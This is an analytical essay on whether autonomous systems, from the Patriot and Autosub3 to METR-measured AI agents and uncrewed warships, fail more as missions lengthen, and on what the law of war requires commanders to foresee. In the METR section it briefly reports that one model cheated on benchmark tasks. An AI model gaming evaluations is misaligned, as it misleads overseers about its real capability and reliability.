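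The first three missions under the ice went to plan. The fourth was meant to go twice as far in. Autosub3's collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice 55 km from the edge, but it returned to open water with a damaged nose. It had discovered a ridge 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to survey it. Three experts at the centre put the chance that such a collision would destroy the vehicle at 58%. With that estimate included, the model gave a risk of about 5% for each new mission and 9% for the two together. The director approved them, and Autosub3 returned from both.

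The updated model is a Weibull curve, a formula for failure rates that steadily rise or fall. Its shape parameter is 0.57, and a value below 1 means the rate falls with distance. Without monitoring, the curve gives a 6.9% risk of loss over 30 km and 13% over 100 km. If the rate were constant, a 6.9% risk over 30 km would grow to 21% over 100 km. Splitting the 100 km into ten missions of 10 km would raise the total risk to 32%, because each mission repeats the first kilometres, where the failure rate is highest.

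The 5% estimate may be too low, because it depends on how the distance is counted. Brito and Griffiths based it on 100 km under the ice with a monitoring distance of 48 km, and their curve gives 5% if the 100 km includes the monitored 48 km. If all 100 km came after the monitored distance, the risk of loss would be about 8% per mission and 15% across both. The two safe returns can't show which estimate is right, since even a vehicle with a 30% risk of loss on each mission would return from both about half the time.

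*A Bayesian Approach to Predicting Risk of AUV Loss During their Missions* later widened the model by separating the environment's effect on the vehicle from its effect on the support ship. In *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations*, Loh, Brito and colleagues (2023) object that such analyses tend to concentrate on technical matters and neglect organisational ones. The Patriot case supports this objection, because the Army had already corrected the software by the time of the attack, but the warning and the delivery of the corrected software failed.

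### Robots in offices and care homes

Indoor robots have run for longer than Autosub3, in places that people keep rearranging. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that worked in an Austrian care home and a British office building in 2014 and 2015. The robots guided visitors, checked fire doors and drove themselves to a charging station. A run ended when a robot failed beyond recovery or when an expert had to step in unasked. The 43 runs totalled 104 days. They lasted 58 hours on average, and the longest lasted 28 days.

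Repairs between trials made the runs much longer. The 36 runs of 2014 lasted 28 hours on average, and most failures came from crashes and deadlocks in the team's software. The seven runs of 2015 lasted almost nine days on average. Bugs in the team's software ended two of them, faults in other hardware or software ended four, and a decorator ended one by switching the robot off. The 28-day run stopped because the motors no longer responded to commands.

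Seven runs are too few to show whether the hazard rate rose or fell during a run. They total about 1,500 hours, with one failure every nine days on average. If the hazard rate had been constant, there would have been about a 27% chance that at least one of the seven runs lasted 28 days or more. The longest run is therefore no evidence that a robot becomes more reliable after surviving its first week.

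Smaller failures were common during the runs. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from getting stuck or lost, and 900 succeeded, meaning that no further failure followed within a minute or a metre. In the office building, the successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks. When a robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut the drive and the robot had to ask passers-by to push it free. A robot that ran for 28 days without an expert therefore still relied on people nearby, and the radar-hunting drone in the earlier example has no such help.

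Whenever a robot docked to charge, the team's software also reset the robot's estimated position to the dock's known location, so navigation errors from drift could build up only between charges. The robots also recorded which routes had caused trouble at which times and planned around them. Hawes and colleagues say this made navigation more robust, in which case running longer reduced one of the risks.

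A later trial had similar interruptions. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that patrolled one floor of a building during office hours in a 16-day deployment. It patrolled for 69% of the available time, and people had to intervene several times, once because a failed docking attempt had triggered an emergency shutdown.

### Ships without crews

Navies now want vessels that run for months with nobody on board to repair them. The most ambitious example is the USX-1 Defiant, a 55-metre ship with no bridge, galley or cabins, developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its published endurance figures are mostly goals:

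- DARPA's *NOMARS USX-1 Defiant By the numbers* (2026) gives the design aim as up to one year at sea without human intervention.
- An engineer at Serco, the builder, listed "90% reliability at sea for a year" among the key features, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*.
- Arc Boats, a supplier, claims that the ship can stay out for up to 90 days, in a press release that appears as Seapower's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026).

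The reported voyages are much shorter. In September 2025 DARPA announced the start of an extended endurance demonstration, and Defiant made its first ocean passage, covering more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days. A refuelling trial followed, using water in place of fuel. N1's *S dužinom od 55 metara i težinom od 240 tona*, a Croatian news article, relays these details from DARPA's own account.

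The ship has also kept changing. In March 2026 it was at sea to test changes to its autonomy and control software, according to DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026). In November Arc was still developing and integrating the electrical system, which the company says long crewless missions depend on. Hours at sea with the old software and electrical system are weaker evidence of how the ship will perform with new ones.

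A smaller boat, the T38 Devil Ray, has run for longer. In a U.S. Navy trial off California, it operated for 192 hours with nobody aboard and no escort boats, went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position there for an extended period and returned by itself, as Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim because the Navy did not build the boat, but the Navy may not be impartial because it wants to use this type of vessel.

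Even if nothing went wrong in those 192 hours, the failure rate could still be as high as one every 64 hours, by the rule of three. Demonstrating Serco's figure of 90% for a year with 95% confidence would take 29 separate one-year missions at sea without a failure.

### Hours, kilometres and surroundings

Only the Patriot's failure clearly grew with running time, counted from the last restart. An old Patriot battery that had just been restarted was therefore safer than a new one on its third day of continuous running.

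For Autosub3, Brito and Griffiths measured risk by distance, reasoning that distance and time depend on each other. This is reasonable for a flooded mechanism or a loose connector, but the collision also depended on where the vehicle was. A submarine circling in open water for the same number of hours could not have hit an ice shelf. The robots' trouble near doors and desks also depended on their route, and the decorator might have arrived on any day of the run.

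A single failure rate for the ten-hour radar hunt would therefore mix risks that grow in different ways. The commander would do better to measure navigation error from the last reliable position fix, and to count faults present at launch once per flight, however long the flight lasts. Shorter missions reduce navigation error and the number of strangers who enter the square, but splitting the hunt into more flights means encountering launch faults more often. A strict limit on running time would have saved the soldiers at Dhahran, but according to the Autosub3 engineers' own model, it would have raised that vehicle's risk over a given distance.

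This evidence comes from very few machines, and they are not a random sample. GAO investigated the Dhahran battery because a Scud arrived while its clock was badly wrong. If no Scud had arrived, another battery could have run just as long without anyone noticing the error, especially as American units kept no recordings. The figures for the robot, submarine and ship come mainly from the people who built or operated them, who also had some choice over which trials to publish.

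The robots, the submarine and the ships also had no targets to strike and faced no enemy trying to deceive them. Their thousands of hours of operation include no case in which a lawful target became unlawful or a ceasefire removed the reason for the mission.

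## Do today's AI systems fail more as they run longer?

The Patriot lost accuracy because of a rounding error that its programmers had written into it. Software that learns from examples can also get worse with time, in two ways. The world may come to differ from the examples while the software stays the same, or a system that works in many dependent steps may base later steps on earlier mistakes. A drone that only has to recognise trucks is mainly at risk from changes in the world. Accumulating mistakes matter more for AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Researchers have better data on agents than on weapons, so the answer for weapons depends largely on how far the agent data apply to them.

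### A fixed model in a changing world

Developers train a recognition model by giving it labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The model learns to rely on whatever features separated the categories in those images. If most of the radar trucks in them stood on dry summer ground, the model may have learned to use the ground's colour and may miss the same truck in snow. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, and cites benchmarks in which even models built for a particular field handled some kinds of shift better than others.

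Colijn and Podar (2025) apply the idea to war in their white paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which contains no measurements. A weapon trained in one environment may become less accurate as the conflict goes on and changes that environment. The correct answer for the same image can also change, for instance when an army adopts new uniforms or a legal definition changes.

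A change in the mix of vehicles can also make a weapon strike more wrong targets, even if its recognition gets no worse. Suppose the radar-hunting drone recognises 95% of radar vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for them. If ten radar vehicles and twenty trucks pass beneath it at dusk, about 2% of its matches are wrong. If two radar vehicles and two hundred trucks pass later in the night, about half of its matches are wrong. Its error rates never change, so a test of those rates would reveal no problem. The drone causes part of the change in the mix, since every radar vehicle it destroys or scares away raises the share of civilian trucks among the remaining vehicles.

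Several recent tests with aerial images are relevant to drift, though none measures how accuracy changes during a mission. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) comes closest. It provides six sets of images under different simulated weather conditions, six baseline detection models, and test sets of mixed weather that differ significantly from the training data. Weather can change within a single flight, but simulated weather only approximates real weather.

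*Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts* (2025) tests a farming object detector on images from different periods. The detector's mean average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections, was close to 1 on the training images and 0.888 on the main test set. Part of the drop in performance therefore came from fitting the training images too closely rather than from ageing.

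*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), an analysis of many earlier studies, reports a much larger loss. The language model GPT-4o scored 84.9 on average on three sets of single images and 21.4 on a set that combined images from different times. This suggests that such a model would be poor at noticing that a place has changed since the drone last flew over it. It isn't evidence that the model got worse over time, because comparing images across time is a harder task.

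Little of the drift that builds up over months happens during a ten-hour mission. If a detector steadily lost 12 percentage points of accuracy in a year, it would lose about 0.014 points in ten hours. Real drift may come in jumps instead. Suppose the enemy changes the appearance of its radar trucks at random times, on average once every 60 days. The chance of a change during a particular ten-hour mission is 0.7%. If the developers last trained the model six months before launch, the chance of at least one change since then is 95%. A commander worried about slow drift should therefore ask how old the training data are, because shortening the mission barely reduces that risk. Shorter missions are more useful against changes that occur within hours, such as fog, nightfall or a road filling with refugees.

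### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes the best-known measurements of AI agents on long tasks. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no good measurements, it uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

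The time horizon thus measures difficulty. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon does not necessarily run for twelve hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. By that standard, a drone that searches the same square all night is repeating a short task.

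Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
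| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, so the 50% figure for Mythos can't be relied on. The next highest, for Claude Opus 4.6, has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is. When METR introduced the current tasks in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

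Stronger models have since made the measurement harder. METR could not settle on a 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the agent cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers tasks in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

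### Does an agent have a half-life?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on a one-day task would succeed a quarter of the time on a two-day task. This would follow if a long task consisted of many small steps and the agent had to get every one of them right, without recovering from mistakes.

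The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

Other models fit a constant hazard less well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the original set of tasks and found an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. On the newer tasks, the ratio was 0.17, so part of the extreme result came from the choice of tasks. But all six ratios in the table are below 0.32, the ratio a constant hazard implies. The agents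 therefore fail more often on short tasks than they would under a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon.

Hamilton (2026) fitted the data with a Weibull curve, as the Autosub3 engineers did, and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. He reports that the agents' values cluster around 0.6, which predicts a ratio of 0.15, close to most ratios in the table. The human value was about 0.37, so people's success falls off more slowly on very long tasks than the agents' does.

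### Unequal tasks or safer agents?

A falling curve may reflect differences in task difficulty rather than an agent becoming more reliable as it works. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his original proposal. If half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours, with a constant hazard in each group, the agent's overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, just as the drones with a bad component did in the earlier mixed-batch example.

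Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so difficulty increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

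Errors in the human times widen the gap further. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tentatively estimated that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Together these corrections would multiply the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon by 1.7. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio would rise from 0.17 to 0.29, close to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. METR could not rule out much larger corrections or none at all.

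Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind, however precisely METR measures it, cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. Repeated attempts can help. If the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks, an agent succeeds on both of two attempts at a one-hour task exactly as often as on one attempt at a two-hour task, because both require getting through two hours at the same hazard. If the hazard fell during a task, success on the two-hour task would be more common than two one-hour successes, because the second hour would be safer than a fresh first hour. It would be less common if the hazard rose.

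In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, the comparison pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. The newer data are less clear. Three of five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches, but none of ten did in an analysis limited to tasks with measured human times. The argument also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the same pattern appears without any change during the run. Hamilton's curves are therefore weak evidence that an agent that has worked well for three hours will be safer in the fourth.

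### Making the same task longer

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the type of task fixed and changing only the number of steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine language models, all of them older or smaller than the current best. In one task the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, where each link became visible only after the agent had inspected the one before. Three of the strongest performers had these success rates:

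| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the hazard per step is constant, doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. Qwen's 87% at 8 steps should then have fallen to 76% at 16, and chance is unlikely to explain the actual 13%. DeepSeek's 67% should have fallen to 45%, but chance could easily explain the actual 27%. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts for each figure. Qwen made no mistakes at 2 or 4 steps, which shows how misleading short tests can be.

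Mittal also reports that in longer runs, the average accuracy of single steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and concludes that the hazard, the chance of a first mistake at each step, rises. That doesn't follow, because the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. In a 30-step run with a constant hazard of 3%, where every step after the first mistake is also wrong, average accuracy would fall from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten. The distinction may not matter much to a commander, since an agent that stays wrong does harm either way. But it does matter for reviews, because putting an agent back on track is more useful if it cannot recover by itself.

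Clearing an agent's memory may not be enough to do that. Restarting the Patriot removed its clock error, but when Mittal shortened the agents' record of their earlier steps, their success rate fell more steeply with task length. The agents evidently needed some of what the shorter record left out. The tasks were artificial, and the study was the work of a single researcher. Some of the paper's projections to other benchmarks also contradict its own formula, so its raw results deserve more weight than its conclusions.

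### What carries over to weapons

Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. A drone with narrow recognition software usually judges each image more or less separately, so misjudging one truck does not make it misjudge the next. It also has no long plan that could go wrong. METR's figures are no basis for estimating how many hours such a drone can safely search.

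The lesson about unequal difficulty does carry over. A recognition model may get the same object wrong every time it sees it, just as GPT-5 failed a third of its medium-length tasks on every attempt. Suppose a drone strikes a truck only after matching it to its target on three looks. If it wrongly matches a civilian truck on 1% of looks, and the looks are independent, the chance of three wrong matches in a row is one in a million. If instead 1% of civilian trucks have a shape that the drone mistakes for its target on every look, the chance for each truck is still 1%, and after a hundred different trucks there is a 63% chance that the drone has met at least one with such a shape. Extra looks at the same vehicle don't reduce this risk, which depends on how many different vehicles the drone meets and so grows with the mission's time and area.

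Weapons that receive a broad goal and plan their own attack are more like METR's agents, and for them the published horizons are probably too optimistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The tasks involve no other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. The drone over the square has four missiles, an enemy trying to deceive it, and no way to undo a strike. The difference seems large even in ordinary office work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR-based forecasts imply. It adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

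### Will better models make long missions safe?

The models are improving quickly. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days on METR's current fit. Ord attributes the gains to a lower chance of failure at each point in the task. Someone could reasonably conclude that any fixed limit on mission length will soon be out of date.

Halving a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per hour lowers the risk of failure during a ten-hour mission from 9.5% to 4.9%. If the commander then doubles the mission to twenty hours, the risk returns to 9.5%. Each mission also spends, on average, about twice as many hours in an unnoticed failed state as the original ten-hour mission did, although half as many missions are needed to cover the same total time.

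METR can also measure horizons only at success rates well below what a weapon needs. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes if its hazard were constant, and about 37 seconds if it followed a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because curves that fit the data about equally well give very different values at that level. METR explains that measuring them directly would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

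More reliable software also removes only part of the risk. Suppose the software and the surroundings each contribute 0.005 failures per hour, so that a ten-hour mission has a 9.5% risk. If developers make the software ten times as reliable, the mission can last about 18 hours at the same risk. Even if the software never failed, the mission could last only 20 hours at that risk, because civilians would still arrive and ceasefires would still begin as often as before. A more capable system might also lower the risk from the surroundings by recognising some of these changes and holding its fire, though it could not recognise a ceasefire without a radio link.

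## What must the person who activates the system foresee under the law of war?

However reliable the drone's software becomes, someone has to decide at 20:00 whether every strike it might make in the next ten hours will be lawful. The general rules on attacks set no time limit, but in its 2025 paper the ICRC argued that they still restrict how long an autonomous weapon may run, because they require a person to foresee what it might strike. The rules come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but lawyers generally regard these rules as customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

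### From human judgement to a bounded mission

States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can comply with IHL only through the decisions of people. The Protocol therefore addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can measure a truck's outline, but according to the ICRC, a person must judge whether the truck is a military objective and whether the machine's measurements are good enough for the attack to be lawful.

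A person can make these judgements only before activating an autonomous weapon, because afterwards it can strike without anyone's approval. When activating it, the commander does not know which vehicle will trigger a strike, or where or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The assessment must allow for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes after activation. Nobody can do this for an unlimited range of situations, so the commander must restrict the targets, area, duration, number of strikes and situations of use until few enough outcomes remain to assess.

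The ICRC's standard covers reasonably foreseeable changes, and elsewhere refers to predicting a weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. A stricter duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would, if taken literally, rule out all weapons, since any missile can malfunction. A commander can foresee that something may happen without knowing whether it will. In the earlier model of the square, there was a 33% chance that a civilian would enter during the ten hours, so the commander cannot base the legality of the mission on the square staying empty. The strikes must be lawful even if a civilian enters, perhaps because the missiles have a small blast and no civilian vehicle emits the radar's signal.

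Sometimes the person who could foresee a problem is not the one who activates the system. Before the Scud hit Dhahran, the Patriot's project office had the data to calculate when the system would fail, but the crew did not. The ICRC expects commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them, but that does not help if an office never passes on a warning. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons (SIPRI, 2021) found disagreement about who bears the duty. Some states and experts place it on a single commander, while others would share it among everyone in the chain of command who contributes to choosing targets.

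Governments also dispute the argument's starting point. According to SIPRI, some states and experts think IHL mainly aims to prevent unlawful effects, so a machine could do part of the legal evaluation if it did so accurately. SIPRI cites submissions by the United States, Israel and Russia as examples. Others reply that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage takes human judgement that nobody can program in advance. In 2019 the states discussing these weapons at the United Nations agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, but did not settle how far people may rely on a machine in making those decisions.

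SIPRI notes that both sides of the disagreement expect the user to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects, but they differ over how much of the work technology can do. If trials showed that the drone reliably held its fire whenever people stood near a radar, its commander could vouch for a longer mission than the commander of a drone that ignored them, though both would have the same duty to foresee the effects.

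### How each judgement goes out of date

Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The radar vehicle passes the first test because of its nature, as a tank or a warship does. A hill may pass it because of its location, a bridge because of its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because of its use while soldiers are staying there.

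A civilian lorry that the enemy borrows to carry troops also qualifies only by its use. On an invented night, the status of the two vehicles might change as follows:

| Time | Event | Radar vehicle | Borrowed lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | The radar is scanning and the lorry is full of soldiers | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| 21:30 | The soldiers get out and the owner drives the lorry home | Lawful target | Protected |
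| 01:00 | The army borrows the lorry again | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| 03:00 | Refugees stop beside both vehicles | Lawful only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive | Lawful only if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| 05:00 | The commander's own troops capture both vehicles | No longer a target | No longer a target |

The lorry looks the same whether it is carrying troops or being used by its owner, so a target profile based on shape cannot distinguish between the two uses. The Protocol also requires an attacker to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian if there is doubt. For these reasons, the ICRC thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an autonomous weapon strikes only lawful targets unless its targets are limited to objects that are military by nature. In the ICRC's view, activating such a weapon against troop carriers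 would be an indiscriminate attack if similar civilian vehicles were likely to trigger it.

How long a commander's assessment at launch remains reliable depends on the type of target. Suppose the enemy keeps a borrowed lorry for three hours on average, with the same chance of returning it at any moment, and does not borrow it again. Suppose a radar vehicle stops being a lawful target once in 500 hours on average. After ten hours, there is a 98% chance that the radar vehicle is still a lawful target, but only a 3.6% chance that the lorry is. A commander who wanted 98% confidence in both assessments could allow ten hours to strike the radar vehicle but less than four minutes to strike the lorry.

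The radar vehicle is military by nature, but an attack on it must also satisfy the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), as the last two rows of the table show. The commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage in advance, and both can change. The harm rises if refugees stop beside the radar, and the advantage depends on what destroying the radar would still achieve.

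Lawyers also disagree about which military advantage to count. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those on several radars to clear the way for one air raid, provided the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. In the radar hunt, the commander could then value each strike by its contribution to the aircraft's safe crossing. But if the aircraft cross early, at 02:00, destroying a radar at 04:00 no longer contributes to their safety. It may still be useful, but that remaining value alone must justify any civilian deaths. A commander who knows that the crossing time might change should allow for this before launch.

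Article 51(4)(c) prohibits means of combat whose effects the attacker cannot limit as IHL requires. The ICRC reads this as covering effects beyond the attacker's control in time or space. It also says that using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict in the circumstances is like firing blind. By this reasoning, the same weapon could be acceptable on a short mission and indiscriminate on a long one. In the earlier model of drifting temperature, the chance of leaving the tested envelope was 2.5% after four hours and 42% after sixteen, so a commander could reasonably claim to know how the heat sensor would behave for four hours, but hardly for sixteen.

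Lost contact most undermines Article 57(2)(b), the duty to call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would be unlawful, because a commander with no link to the drone has no way to find this out. The ICRC therefore wants designers to let users monitor and stop autonomous weapons, or to build in self-neutralisation where that is not feasible. It does not consider orders given before the attack a sufficient precaution by themselves. SIPRI reports that Venezuela and a group of nine states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, also read the rules on precautions as indirectly requiring supervision.

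Other states reply that the Protocol requires only precautions that are feasible at the time, and that a general duty to supervise could outlaw every missile that cannot be recalled after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed. The argument about missiles is persuasive for the HARM, because people are unlikely to learn anything new and act on it during its few minutes of flight, but it is much weaker for a ten-hour search. The ICRC adds that attackers cannot excuse a lack of precautions by saying that their choice of weapon made precautions impossible. The rules may require them to use another feasible weapon if it would reduce harm to civilians by allowing someone to intervene.

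### One attack or many?

These rules regulate an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The definition does not specify when an attack begins or ends. Suppose the drone fires two missiles at one radar at 21:00, one at a second radar nearby at 21:05, and its last at a third radar 15 km away at 04:00. The commander may have launched anything from one to four attacks, depending on the interpretation:

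| What counts as one attack | Attacks that night | Consequence for duration |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot, with a fresh human judgement | 4 | Almost no unsupervised searching |
| Each target engaged, starting at activation | 3 | As long as the commander can foresee every strike |
| Each group of strikes close in time and space | 2 | Probably until one group ends, unless a person can verify again |
| Each activation | 1 | The word "attack" sets no limit |

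The ICRC holds the view in the second row, under which all three attacks in this example began at 20:00. This makes the commander responsible for each attack at 20:00, the only time when a person is still deciding. There is a precedent in a 1996 treaty on landmines, under which several rules normally used for attacks apply once someone lays the mine. An odd consequence of the ICRC's view is that whether an attack began at 20:00 can depend on whether a radar vehicle drives into the square seven hours later. The ICRC defends the view partly by arguing that people have to make the legal assessment and can do so only before activation. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks a machine may make part of the assessment later.

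SIPRI describes another interpretation, in which an attack begins when the weapon puts a person or object in direct danger. That could be when the system is activated, when its sensors pick out a possible target, or when it selects that target for a strike. In a 2019 working paper that SIPRI quotes, the United States argued that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all". If so, the rules on attacks might not by themselves require the commander to have assessed every strike by 20:00. But the commander would still have legal duties before the first radar appeared, because IHL also requires constant care in military operations generally, and some of its rules apply to people who are still planning an attack.

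In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands, argues for the approach in the third row. He rejects counting each shot as an attack, because that would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, and counting each activation as an attack, because that would permit extensive autonomous activity. In an example from the Asser Institute (2024), a commander activates a weapon at noon and it fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At 15:00 the commander activates it again, and it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting by shot gives thirteen attacks, by target eight and by activation two. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon counts as one group and the other four tanks, which stood apart, count separately.

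Kwik also uses the scope of an attack to determine how often the commander's duty to verify or cancel arises. In the radar hunt, the duty would presumably arise again before the strike at 04:00, when nobody can reach the drone. That makes it hard to justify leaving the drone active for the seven hours after the first two radars. But Kwik holds that what counts as close in time and space depends on context, so his approach does not set a standard number of hours either.

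The broadest interpretation, in which each activation is one attack, worries the British organisation Article 36. In remarks to a United Nations meeting, Article 36 (2015) argued that an attack "must be bounded in time and space", because otherwise the commander cannot gather and weigh the information needed to judge whether the use of force is lawful. A background paper, Article 36 (2016), adds that if a whole operation counted as one attack, it could be judged lawful on its expected overall results even though some strikes within it would be unlawful by themselves.

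Suppose a month-long hunt is likely to destroy forty radars in open country and one nearly worthless radar beside a crowded shelter. The deaths at the shelter would seem excessive when weighed against that one radar, but might not when weighed against all forty-one. The ICRC insists that an attack as a whole must be finite, but this does not fully prevent the deaths from being weighed against the total, since a month is finite too. It also requires that the strikes belong together, which helps more because the commander must explain how destroying the radar at the shelter helps the rest of the operation.

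The ICRC's approach lets the commander assess several attacks together before launch. Article 36 is stricter on this point, holding that a machine may not move from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgement each time and has some means of acting on it. Under that rule, the whole radar hunt would have to qualify as a single, suitably small attack, or someone would have to be able to step in between strikes.

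### Does "must foresee" mean "must be short"?

The duty to foresee limits a mission's duration only insofar as the relevant facts become harder to foresee over time, which depends on the place. Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, and that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit. It claims that, in equally complex environments, more time and more area mean less control. SIPRI found that a similar view was dominant among states. The more an environment changes and the more likely civilians are to be in it, the closer in time to the use of force the commander must make the legal assessment. In a static area without civilians, the commander can make it earlier.

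The earlier model of civilians entering the square suggests how large the difference could be. In a desert where arrivals are a hundred times rarer, the chance of an arrival takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to reach 33%, rather than ten hours. In a city district with ten arrivals per square kilometre every hour, the chance reaches 33% for a single square kilometre in under two and a half minutes, and thousands of people may already live there when the weapon starts. A short time limit is therefore not needed to protect civilians in the desert, and is not enough to protect them in the city.

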